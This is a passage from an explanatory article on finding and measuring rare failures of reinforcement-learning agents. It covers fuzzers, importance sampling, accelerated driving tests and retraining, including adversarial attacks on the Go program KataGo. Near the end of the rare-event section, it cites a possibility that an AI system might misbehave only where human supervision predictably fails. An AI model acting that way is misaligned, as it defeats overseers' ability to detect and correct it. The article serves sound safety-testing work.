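Some of these changes were probably due to chance rather than learning. For the humanoid, 439 failures became successes and 406 successes became failures, which is roughly what would happen if many borderline poses could end in either success or failure. DreamTest still ranked failures best with the new labels, by 97% on parking, 12% on the humanoid and 39% on the road.

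### Failures with no precedent

Testers who train a predictor on old failures assume that the finished agent will fail in similar ways. Uesato and colleagues state that this approach is insufficient if the finished agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

This can happen when an agent learns the harmful behaviour late. For example, some agents in Tartu learned to detour around the stop line. An agent early in training that can barely follow its lane would rarely manage this, so testers would learn little from its crashes about which junctions lead agents to take the detour.

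A predictor can also miss failures when training never included the relevant situations. The mouse trained only with the cheese in the corner, so a predictor trained on its log cannot learn that moving the cheese matters. The predictor may be excellent at finding mazes in which the mouse gets lost on the way to the corner, but miss the much larger failure that occurs when the cheese is moved. Predictors are therefore much more useful for situations that training drew too rarely than for those it left out.

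Xu and colleagues tested how well DreamTest's predictions hold beyond the training data. On familiar kinds of configuration, DreamTest ranked a failing configuration above a successful one 82% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The figure was 81% for unusual starting positions and 63% for parking spaces that never appeared as targets in the log.

As a precaution, testers can treat unfamiliar configurations as suspicious. For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues used a predictor designed to give higher failure estimates for configurations far from its training examples. Testers can also spend half of their episodes on random configurations. This at most roughly doubles the number of episodes the search needs, and it doesn't depend on the predictor being right. Neither precaution helps with the mouse unless someone changes the generator so that it can move the cheese.

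### Searching for the likeliest accident

Other searches don't need a training log. Adaptive stress testing controls the simulator's random events, such as sensor errors and pilots' reactions, without changing the agent. It uses reinforcement learning to train a second agent to cause an accident through these events.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes how this works for ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The failure is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The second agent chooses the seeds for the simulator's random number generators, because the simulator contains models of sensors, aircraft and pilots, and controlling every quantity separately would be complicated.

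At each step, its reward is the logarithm of the probability of what just happened. An encounter that ends without a near collision brings an infinite penalty. The logarithms add up to

log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log P_T = log(P₁ × P₂ × … × P_T)

so the highest reward goes to the most probable sequence of events that ends in a near collision. Three unlucky events with a probability of 0.1 each cost 6.9 points, using natural logarithms, while a single one-in-a-million event costs 13.8. Without this rule, the search could find plenty of collisions by making pilots behave absurdly.

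*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes tests of ACAS X prototypes, carried out while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing the system. The researchers, who were part of the team validating it, simulated encounters involving two or three aircraft and passed the most likely near collisions on to the developers. They also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace, because it is a particular concern if a new system fails where the old one succeeds.

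The result is only as realistic as the probabilities in the simulator. Searching for the most likely accident also tends to find one kind of accident, so a developer who wants to find different weaknesses has to search in other ways as well.

### Starting where a mistake would be fatal

A tester can skip the uneventful part of an episode and start the agent in a dangerous situation. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Tappler, Cano and colleagues did this with agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros.

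The researchers first ran a search program that plays the game. Whenever Mario dies, the program goes back to an earlier position and tries another move, until it completes the level. The places where it had to turn back show which parts of the level are dangerous. The researchers call a position a boundary state if Mario can still survive from it, but some move could lead to a position where death is certain.

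If the game has random elements, trying a move once isn't enough. The number of repetitions needed to observe an outcome of probability p with confidence c is

log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

which is 22 for an outcome with a probability of 10% and a confidence of 90%.

To test an agent, the researchers replayed the successful route up to a boundary state, gave the agent control and checked whether Mario died within 40 moves. They ran this test ten times from each position, including positions slightly before and after the boundary state. They left out positions where death was already certain, because failing there would not be the agent's fault.

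An agent with only two moves, running and jumping to the right, died in about 10% of the tests at boundary states. An agent with a larger set of moves died in 38%. It had the least trouble at the boundary states near the start of the level, which it had visited most often in training. It was trained for twice as long as the developers of the underlying program recommend. Finding the route took a few minutes on a laptop, while training took several days on a computer cluster.

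Agents that earned higher rewards usually died less often, but among agents with little training, the one that died least often also earned the least. The tests don't show how often an agent would die in normal play, since it might never reach some of these positions by itself. They also cover only dangers along the single route that the search program found. This may be enough in a level that mostly runs from left to right, but a city has far more routes.

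### Building on promising tests

Fuzzers repeatedly change a starting set of configurations, and differ mainly in which results count as promising:

- MDPFuzz favours configurations whose changed versions lower the agent's reward.
- CureFuzz also looks for novelty. It trains one network to predict the output of another, fixed network. The prediction is poor for unfamiliar scenarios, so the error serves as a measure of how new a scenario is.
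- SeqDivFuzz stops a test early if the sequence of states resembles earlier ones, which leaves more time for unusual tests.
- Quality-diversity search sorts tests by the agent's behaviour and looks for the worst result within each kind. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues used a search of this type to find difficult terrain for walking robots.

A related method trains a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators, on normal episodes. It then adjusts the model to produce configurations that lead to episodes with unusual endings.

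Low reward is a poor guide to failures when the agent is very good. Lin and colleagues point out that in the pole-balancing task Cart Pole, every successful episode earns the same reward, even if the pole nearly fell. Their method therefore starts with difficult tests instead of following the reward. It also spreads its tests evenly, because an agent can succeed at a hard task and still fail at an easier one.

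### Five methods against random testing

In July 2026, Kang and colleagues compared these four fuzzers and the diffusion model with random testing. They gave each method 12 hours on the same hardware and repeated every run five times. The tasks were MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill; BipedalWalker, in which a two-legged robot crosses rough ground; and the driving simulator CARLA. The agents failed 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of random tests on these tasks, respectively. The researchers used an updated version of MDPFuzz because a replication study by Mazouni and colleagues had cast doubt on its original coverage guidance.

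The table shows the average number of crashes each method found. The last two columns show how many clusters those crashes formed when the researchers grouped them by the agent's behaviour.

| Method | Crashes, MountainCar | Crashes, BipedalWalker | Crashes, CARLA | Behaviours, BipedalWalker | Behaviours, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 13.0 | 2.0 |
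| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| Diffusion model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 2.0 | 8.4 |
| Quality-diversity search | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 16.4 | 4.2 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in every task, and random testing came second in the two simpler ones. Random testing did well there because it spends no time choosing what to test. In BipedalWalker, it ran 445,000 tests, about ten a second, while SeqDivFuzz ran 7,400. Quality-diversity search found crashes in 5.6% of its tests, compared with 1.8% for random testing, but it ran less than a third as many tests.

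Guided testing is more useful when the simulator is slow, because the time spent choosing tests matters less. In CARLA, a random test took about 18 seconds. MDPFuzz caused a crash in 15% of its tests there, compared with 7% for random testing. The ranking of methods in CARLA is uncertain, though, because the results of MDPFuzz and quality-diversity search varied between runs by more than half of their average.

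The crash counts also depend on each method's rules. CureFuzz found 1,000 crashes in BipedalWalker every time, which is the number of configurations it started with. It presumably stops using a configuration once that configuration has produced a crash. In the two simpler tasks, both CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz ran out of configurations long before the 12 hours were over.

A large set of crashes can also be repetitive. The 291 crashes that MDPFuzz found in CARLA formed only two clusters, while the 157 from random testing formed about six. A developer looking for different faults to fix might learn more from the smaller set. No method was best in both the number and variety of crashes. The diffusion model's crashes were the most varied in CARLA but among the least varied in BipedalWalker.

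The methods rarely found crashes from the same starting configurations. Kang and colleagues conclude that each method explores a different part of the input space, and recommend combining them, for example by using MDPFuzz for speed and quality-diversity search for variety. Combining them is sensible, but the low overlap is weaker evidence that they explore different parts of the space than it appears. A starting configuration in BipedalWalker consists of 15 continuous numbers, so two methods would almost never choose exactly the same one, even if both had found the same weakness.

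Another of their experiments suggests that the crashes found by different methods have a lot in common. They trained classifiers to recognise an approaching crash in BipedalWalker from what the robot observed and did over 25 steps. A classifier trained on the crashes found by one method was at least 93% accurate on those found by any other. However, the crash examples came from the last 25 steps before the robot fell, when falls probably look much the same whatever caused them, and recognising that a robot is already stumbling is easier than predicting a stumble from the terrain.

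### Was the task possible at all?

A search that rewards failure can easily succeed by finding configurations that defeat any agent. Similarly, a teacher that looks for low returns can get them by walling in the mouse's cheese so that no agent can reach it. If testers count these impossible tasks as failures, they underestimate the agent and may waste time trying to fix it.

Developers can write rules that exclude such configurations. In Indago's parking task, the target space has to be empty and the car can't start too close to parked vehicles. Rules like these are harder to write for CARLA, where a configuration has 66 numbers describing the route, the weather and the other cars, and many combinations fail for reasons nobody has listed.

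For each task, Kang and colleagues instead chose a strong, independently trained second agent. They ran it on every configuration that made the tested agent crash and counted the crash only if the second agent succeeded. The second agents had failed none of the random tests in the two simpler tasks and 2.5% of those in CARLA.

If the second policy succeeds, that is good evidence that the task was possible. If it also fails, the task may be impossible, or both policies may have the same weakness. Several leading Go programs, for example, fell for the same cyclic attack. A tester who used one of them to check another could have dismissed a position as hopeless even though a human beginner might have found the right move. The method therefore tends to miss faults that agents share, which may be the ones developers most need to know about.

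A planner can avoid this because it doesn't learn from training at all. Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, present a tool called AIProbe, which works in three stages:

1. It generates varied configurations by dividing the range of each setting into equal intervals and sampling from every interval. This covers each setting separately, though not their combinations.
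2. For each configuration, a planner tries sequences of actions in the simulator. It estimates how many actions the goal requires, tries sequences of about that length, and backs up when one leads to an unsafe state.
3. If the planner reaches the goal and the agent doesn't, AIProbe blames the agent. If the planner finds no way to the goal, AIProbe blames the configuration.

Some or all of an agent's failures can come from impossible tasks. In a grid with lava, an agent failed on about 6,800 of 10,000 tasks, but the planner showed that all of these were impossible, so the agent had solved every task that could be solved. When the researchers removed lava from the agent's description of the world, the agent failed on about 2,100 of the 3,200 solvable tasks. In another task, where three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding, about a third of the failures came from impossible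 configurations.

Mehta and colleagues also asked the language model GPT-4o for configurations in which the agent would probably fail. In the lava grid, this raised the number of failures from about 6,800 to 8,800. All the earlier failures were on impossible grids, so most of the additional ones probably were too.

Planning becomes difficult in larger tasks. In Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes, the planner ran out of time on about 7,700 of 10,000 configurations, with a limit of 90 minutes for each. A plan that works proves that the task is possible, but failing to find one proves little unless the planner has tried every possibility. In a comparison with a 30-minute limit, AIProbe's planner classified 817 Flappy Bird tasks as impossible. A breadth-first search, which systematically tries shorter sequences of actions before longer ones, confirmed only 20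 of them as impossible and ran out of time on most of the rest.

The planner also relies on the same actions always having the same effects. In BipedalWalker, tiny rounding errors in the physics calculations add up, so a plan that worked once may not work again, and AIProbe can't determine what caused the agent's failure.

Even a correct plan can lead testers to blame the agent too much. Suppose a mouse has one attempt to find cheese behind one of two identical doors. A planner can try one door in the simulator, return to the earlier state and try the other. It then reports that the task is possible, although the mouse can only guess. A second policy that receives the same observations as the mouse doesn't have this advantage. It might still pick the right door by luck, so testers should run it several times before they blame the mouse.

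## How much testing shows that failures are rare?

A failure search can find a fall within a few dozen episodes, even if the humanoid falls only once in 110,000. Because the search picks configurations likely to make the agent fail, the share of its tests that fail doesn't measure how often the agent will fail in use. To estimate that, testers also have to know how likely each tested configuration is to occur in use.

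### A test without failures

In the simplest method, the tester draws N random configurations, each as likely as it would be in use, and counts the failures. An agent that fails with probability ε per episode gets through all of them without a failure with a probability of about exp(−εN), by the same formula as for a rare event that never comes up in training. This is 5% when εN equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. A tester who sees no failures in

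N = 3/ε

episodes can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below ε. For a rate of one in 10,000, that takes 30,000 episodes. The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate of ε or more would pass such a test at most 5% of the time.

Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should release its car only if the crash rate is below 10^−8 per mile, and to be 95% confident of that, it needs to drive 300 million miles without a crash. Strictly speaking, it has to start the count again whenever its developers change the software.

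An agent whose true failure rate is half of ε is safe enough, but it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3/ε episodes, which fails the test. If developers keep testing new versions until one passes, a version that is not safe enough can pass by luck. If ten versions all have a failure rate of exactly ε, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them passes.

### Measuring the rate

It takes far more episodes to measure a failure rate than to show that it is below some limit. If the true rate is p, the standard error of the measured rate, as a fraction of p, is about

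1/√(pN)

Since pN is the expected number of failures, a standard error of 10% of the failure rate requires about 100 failures. If one episode in 10,000 fails, that takes a million episodes. Testing the humanoid would take 11 million, more than 35 times as many as its training did. At the speed of the random tests described earlier, those 11 million episodes would run for over ten months.

### Drawing risky cases more often

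Importance sampling reduces this cost by testing risky situations more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. Let P(x) be the probability of configuration x in use and f(x) the probability that the agent fails there. The failure rate is the sum of P(x) · f(x) over all configurations. If the tester draws configurations from another distribution q, the same sum can be written as

p = Σ q(x) · [P(x)/q(x)] · f(x)

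The fraction in brackets is the weight. The tester adds up the weights of the episodes that failed and divides by the total number of episodes. On average, this gives the true failure rate, as long as q can draw every configuration in which the agent might fail.

Suppose a hard region, such as icy bends, comes up with probability 0.001 in use. The agent fails there 10% of the time and never fails anywhere else, so its true failure rate is 0.0001. If the tester samples the hard region half the time, each failure gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002.

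| | Random testing | Hard region drawn half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Share of episodes that fail | 0.01% | 5% |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 0.002 |
| Average estimate | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Episodes for a standard error of 10% | 1,000,000 | 1,900 |

### A region the tester never draws

Suppose the agent also always fails in a second region, which has a probability of 0.0005. The true failure rate is then 0.0006. If the tester doesn't know about this region and no episode drawn from q falls in it, the estimate stays at 0.0001. Running more episodes makes the tester more confident in an estimate that is a sixth of the true rate. Random testing would have reached the second region once in 2,000 episodes on average.

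A sensible precaution is to draw half the episodes from the hard region and the other half from the original distribution. Every possible episode then has some chance of being drawn, and the estimate is right on average. But a run of 1,900 episodes still has a 62% chance of missing the second region, and then the estimate is again about 0.0001. If the run finds a single failure there, that failure has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 0.00115, almost twice the true rate. Most runs therefore give an estimate that is too low, and the error can't be detected from their results.

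*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used a mixture of this kind to test a simulated four-legged robot. At risky moments, the method chose the next bump or hollow mainly by predicted risk, but made 1% of its choices uniformly from the 10,000 possible shapes. Over about 120,000 episodes, it measured a failure rate of 0.036%. At that rate, random testing of the same length would have produced about 43 failures, while this method produced at least 681.

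They also ran 50 trials on a real robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. The estimated failure rate was 11%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 17%. With 50 random trials, the interval would have been about 17 percentage points wide instead of 11. But the weights were very uneven, so by a standard formula the 50 trials were equivalent to only about 12 equally weighted ones. A few trials with large weights can dominate such an estimate, so the true uncertainty may be larger than the interval suggests. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose error bounds hold for a limited number of samples, but no such bound can account for a region that is never drawn from q.

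### Letting a failure predictor choose

Testers rarely know in advance where the hard regions are. Uesato and colleagues therefore used the failure predictor from their search, which learns from the failures of earlier versions of the agent, to choose q. Their estimator works like this:

1. It draws a random configuration x and computes the predicted failure probability f(x).
2. It keeps x with a probability of √f(x), and otherwise discards it without running a simulation.
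3. It runs the agent on each configuration it keeps. A failure counts as 1/√f(x) and a success as zero.
4. It averages these numbers and multiplies the result by the average of √f(x) over many random configurations, which requires no simulation either.

The square root comes from minimising the variance. The part of the variance that depends on q is

Σ P(x)² · f(x) / q(x)

and it is smallest when q(x) is proportional to P(x) · √f(x). Suppose two configurations are equally common, and the agent always fails in one and fails 1% of the time in the other. The tester should draw the first ten times as often as the second, not 100 times. The outcome in the second is less certain, so it needs more repetitions than its share of the failures would suggest.

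The researchers measured how many episodes each method needed to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time.

| Task | Random testing | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The reductions, by factors of 14 and 34, are much smaller than in the search for a single failure, where the predictor cut the number of episodes by factors of about 200 and 3,000. A search can stop at the first weakness it finds, but an estimate has to include all the important ones.

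The estimator also helped choose among 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in its training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. With the predictor, the researchers picked a version that was more than three times as reliable. This was useful because reliability didn't improve steadily during training, and the last version wasn't the best.

If the predictor underestimates the risk somewhere, a short test will often give a failure rate that is too low. Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictor missed no important kind of failure, because the estimates would otherwise have varied wildly. They could also compare the estimates with the true rates because they had run 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million with the humanoid. A developer who uses the estimator to avoid running that many episodes can't make this comparison.

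Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tried the predictor on an agent that brakes for obstacles. The predictor found failures far faster than random testing, but its quality varied widely between training runs. They attribute this variation to uneven progress during training, which can make old failures poor predictors of new ones. Random tests are a useful precaution here, as in a failure search. Uesato and colleagues suggest running them alongside the estimator and using the random tests' result if they find several failures.

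### Splitting a rare failure into steps

Multilevel splitting needs no failure predictor, but it does need a measure of how close an episode has come to failure. For a walking robot, this could be how far its body has tilted. The tester picks a series of increasing tilts, the last of which counts as a fall, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run many episodes from the start and save the state of each one that reaches the first tilt.
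2. Start new episodes from the saved states, with fresh random events, and record what share of them reach the next tilt.
3. Repeat this up to the last tilt.
4. Multiply the shares together.

If there are six steps and a tenth of the episodes get through each one, the probability of a fall is 0.1^6, or one in a million. With 1,000 episodes per step, or 6,000 in total, the standard error is about 23% of that probability under ideal conditions. Random testing would need about 18 million episodes for the same accuracy. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes a version of this method called subset simulation, which also replaces one very rare event with a series of more frequent ones.

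The method works well only if the measure of closeness is good. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that efficiency depends strongly on where the tester places the steps. According to *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025), the measure should be higher in states from which failure is more likely, and measures that ignore timing don't work when the failure depends on an unusual delay. The Go program KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning would have been a very bad measure, since it usually stayed above 99% until just before the program lost its ring of stones. Uesato and colleagues didn't use this kind of method because their tests recorded only whether the agent failed.

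In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) train a neural network to choose the random disturbances at each moment, such as small pushes on a pendulum. The network gradually learns to produce episodes like those that failed. At first, near-failures count as partial failures so that the network has something to learn from. In one pendulum test, 200 random episodes included no failures, while 200 episodes from the trained network included falls to both sides.

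Changing the disturbances at every step can let a few episodes determine the whole estimate, because an episode's weight is the product of the weights of all its steps. If each step multiplies the average squared weight by 1.1, 100 steps multiply it by almost 14,000.

### Accelerated driving tests

Traffic makes this problem worse, because a tester could change what every car does at every moment. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) avoids most of the problem by changing only a few of the cars' decisions. Nearly all the simulated cars follow a model of human driving learned from recorded traffic. The one car most likely to cause a crash becomes more likely to make a dangerous manoeuvre, but only at critical moments, and a neural network sets the size of the increase. All the other decisions keep their natural probabilities,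 so they don't affect the weight.

The table shows how many tests it took to measure a car's crash rate to within about 30%, with 90% confidence.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Accelerated test | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
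| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The first row has the strongest support because the researchers also simulated 234 million episodes of ordinary traffic. The car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the accelerated test, but after weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the test's precision.

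The speed-ups on the test tracks are less informative. The real car drove among virtual ones, and the researchers used a simplified traffic model because even an accelerated test with the full model would have taken about 10,000 laps. The car received the positions of the other cars by radio, so the test didn't include errors in recognising them. None of the speed-ups include the computing time for training the network, but the researchers reused one trained network to test a second driving program and got a similar speed-up.

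In all these tests, the crash rate is only as realistic as the traffic model. Feng and colleagues mention a scheme that divides driving conditions into six layers. Their tests vary only two of these, the shape of the road and the movements of other vehicles, and leave out the others, including weather.

They also encountered the missing-region problem. When the network learned only from situations it had chosen itself, it could miss manoeuvres that cause crashes, which made the estimated crash rate too low. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that selected a dangerous manoeuvre with 1% probability at critical moments.

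### A crash every 330 miles

In October 2026, some of the same researchers published a fuller version of the test in two papers (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* describes the method, and *Part II* applies it to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program. From about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban test track, the researchers estimated that the program crashes once every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers.

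The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, and real drivers in Michigan crashed 3.00 times. This close match is limited evidence that the simulation is realistic, because the researchers adjusted how often simulated drivers overlook a nearby car until the frequencies of different types of crash matched crash records. The simulation also gave Autoware the exact positions of other vehicles.

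Autoware crashed so often that random testing could have measured its crash rate to within 10% in about 33,000 miles. The result therefore provides little evidence that the method works for very safe cars. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), two guided methods found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where random testing found none, but finding failures is easier than measuring how often they happen.

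Liu and colleagues' way of choosing dangerous manoeuvres may also miss some weaknesses. They estimate the danger by simulating a human driver in place of the car under test, so the method won't test a situation more often if people handle it easily, even if the car fails there. Such failures may be common, since they cite a finding that over 90% of self-driving car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Their testing still found one, in which Autoware froze in a small roundabout when another car edged in at a particular position. The developers have since fixed the bug.

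### When the situations change

A measured failure rate holds only for the distribution of situations that the tester assumed. In the example with one hard region, the agent fails once in 10,000 episodes because icy bends have a probability of 0.001. In a colder city where they have a probability of 0.05, the same agent would fail once in 200. A tester who has recorded the failure rate for each kind of situation can work this out without new simulations, by replacing the old probabilities with the new ones:

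p_new = Σ P_new(k) · f(k), summed over the kinds of situation k

This works only if the tester knows the new probabilities and has tested every kind of situation that matters. It also assumes that the agent fails as often as before in each kind of situation, which might not be true if the ice in the new city is more slippery.

The same limit applies outside simulators. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a language model produces a particular rare output by chance. The method alters the model's parameters to make the output more common, then weights the samples to correct for the change. The tests included events as rare as one in a billion. *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists estimating such low probabilities as an open problem and defines the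 problem for "a formally specified input distribution".

An opponent can choose the agent's situations instead of drawing them from such a distribution. Someone who can steer the agent into the hard region will see it fail 10% of the time, and someone who discovers the second region will see it fail every time, even though the overall failure rate is only 0.0006. AISI's agenda raises the possibility that the opponent could be an AI system itself, misbehaving only in the rare cases where human supervision will predictably fail. A developer who expects an opponent therefore needs to know the highest failure rate in any situation the opponent can bring about. Random testing is a poor way to find it, because the worst situation may almost never arise by chance.

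## Does retraining on the failures close the gap?

Developers usually respond to a failure by training the agent on it. They search for configurations on which the agent fails, add them to the training data, continue training and search again. They can repeat this for as long as their budget lasts. After training this way, the walking robots Cassie and ANYmal failed far less often on difficult terrain.

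### What to measure after each round

Developers should first rerun the agent on the failures used to retrain it, several times each if chance affects the outcome. An agent can pass this test by learning only those cases, so developers should also search for new failures in the retrained agent, at least as thoroughly as they did the first time. Finally, they should check for regressions, which are failures in situations the old agent handled well.

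Regressions can set a limit on what the loop achieves. Suppose the agent fails in a share p of situations. One round repairs a share r of those failures, but causes new failures in a share g of all situations. The new failure rate is

p_new = (1 − r) × p + g

If every round of retraining repairs the same fraction r of the failures and breaks the same fraction g of situations, the failure rate settles at g/r. For example, if each round repairs half of the failures but breaks one situation in 1,000, the failure rate will never fall below one in 500.

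### Repairing a two-legged walker

In their July 2026 comparison of fuzzers, Kang and colleagues also tried to repair the agent for BipedalWalker, using the crashes each method had found. They left out CARLA because the training would have taken more than a month.

For each repair, the researchers split the crashes into single time steps and mixed 10,000 of these with 90,000 steps from the agent's original training. Each crash step was ten times as likely to be sampled as an ordinary one, so crash steps made up just over half of what the network learned from. After 50,000 small updates, they ran the fuzzers for another 12 hours from the same starting configurations as before. The table shows how the number of crashes changed.

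| Source of the crashes used for repair | Found by the same method | Found by random testing | Found by MDPFuzz | Found by quality-diversity search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −8.1% | −24.5% | −51.2% |
| MDPFuzz | −19.5% | −10.7% | −19.5% | −59.3% |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +47.8% | +26.1% | −57.7% |
| Diffusion model | −14.1% | +27.6% | +15.3% | +2.9% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | −17.5% | −6.7% | −79.5% |
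| Quality-diversity search | −41.5% | +15.1% | +30.7% | −41.5% |

Retraining on the crashes found by quality-diversity search gave the best result when the same search retested the agent, finding 41.5% fewer crashes. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of those crashes, which exposed the agent to more kinds of failure. But random testing and MDPFuzz both found more crashes after this repair than before it. Quality-diversity search also found far fewer crashes after most of the other repairs, so the drop is weak evidence that its own crashes are especially good training material.

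The crash counts also depend on factors other than the agent. Quality-diversity search ran for 12 hours in both this experiment and the main comparison, but it found 2,418 crashes in the unrepaired agent here and 7,330 in the main comparison.

SeqDivFuzz may have found the most useful crashes. It found only 85, but training on them reduced the number of crashes that each of the six methods could then find by between 2.0% and 79.5%. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the method stopping repetitive tests early. Its crashes came from more kinds of terrain than any other method's, though they covered only two kinds of behaviour. Random testing found crashes with almost as many kinds of behaviour as quality-diversity search did, but training on them helped only modestly. If variety explains these results, variety of terrain seems to matter more than variety of behaviour.

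The difference could also come from how the researchers built the training mix. If they sampled crash steps evenly, each of SeqDivFuzz's 85 crashes supplied more than 100 steps, while each of MDPFuzz's roughly 9,000 crashes supplied about one. An agent may learn more from many consecutive steps of a few crashes than from single steps of thousands.

The researchers checked for regressions on 1,000 random configurations they had set aside. The original agent failed on 16 of them. The repair based on quality-diversity search fixed 12 of those failures but added 15 new ones, for a total of 19. If every round of repair fixed and added failures at the same rates, the failure rate would settle at 2%, above the original 1.6%. After the repair based on MDPFuzz, the agent failed on 13 configurations, and nine of those failures were new.

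These numbers are too small to rank the methods. Some of the new failures may also be chance, because tiny rounding errors can change an episode's outcome in this simulator. Rerunning the unrepaired agent on the same configurations would show how many are due to chance.

### KataGo's defences

The Go program KataGo is a harder test of retraining because its opponents can adapt. After researchers published the cyclic attack, in which the adversary surrounds a ring of KataGo's stones, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play training games from positions with such rings, beginning in December 2022. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent.

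*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that the retrained KataGo never lost to the original adversary. But when Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the May 2023 version, it won 47% of games. Another adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the latest attacks to its training, but a new adversary then won 75% of games against the May 2024 version. In all three tests, KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

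One attack from this period exploited the rule against repeating an earlier board position, rather than rings. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones, apparently as part of a sequence in which it would capture one back. The rule forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead survives. The attack works even though KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

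*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* also reports its own run of the full loop, which lasted nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary until its win rate stopped rising, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. With modest search, the final KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had trained against, but it still lost often to the last round's adversary, which it had not trained against.

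The researchers then trained a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, their online collection of example games, this adversary lures the program into building bamboo joints, pairs of stones with a gap between them. These shapes are normally strong, but here they link up into a large ring.

The table shows how often the new adversaries won, depending on how many positions the defended program examined per move. The last column compares all the computation behind the adversary, including earlier versions it built on, with all the computation behind the program.

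| Defended program | New attack | 512 positions | 4,096 positions | 65,536 positions | Adversary's share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last round's adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
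| After nine rounds | Ring, separate adversary | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |

### Why a repair can stay local

A network can do well on new training examples without learning what they have in common. In *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of the attack, KataGo's creator David Wu suggests that the network learned a flawed way to count a group's liberties, the empty points next to it. The method works when the stones branch like a tree but fails when they form a loop. Training on particular loops might teach the network to treat them as exceptions without fixing the method.

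The later attacks fit this explanation. They differ mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the adversary's small group inside it. A person can defend against several of them by capturing the inner group before the ring is captured, and against the separate adversary from the nine-round experiment just by not filling in their own last liberty. The program learned to handle each variation it had seen, but the next variation still worked.

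A different type of network did not solve the problem. The researchers trained a Go program based on a transformer, the design behind most large language models, and estimated that it played at the level of top humans when given enough search. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against this program when the program examined 512 positions per move. After further training, the adversary won 78% even when the program examined 65,536.

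In 2026, KataGo released transformer networks of its own. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. This is good evidence that KataGo has improved at ordinary Go, but earlier versions were already superhuman at that. Only a new adversary trained against the new networks could show whether they resist ring attacks.

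Retraining can also make an agent worse at other things. The same parameters control all its behaviour, so an update that corrects one move can change many others. Training on rare failures also leaves less time for ordinary situations. In the nine-round experiment, 18% of the program's training games were against an adversary, and the final program lost 66% of its games against the undefended KataGo it had started from. KataGo's developers used a far smaller share of such games, which protected its ordinary play but may have limited the defence.

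An agent can also forget a repair once the relevant examples disappear from its training data. This problem seems easier to avoid. The nine-round program kept games from all earlier rounds in its training data, and it could still beat the old adversaries at the end.

### Does another round at least make failures harder to find?

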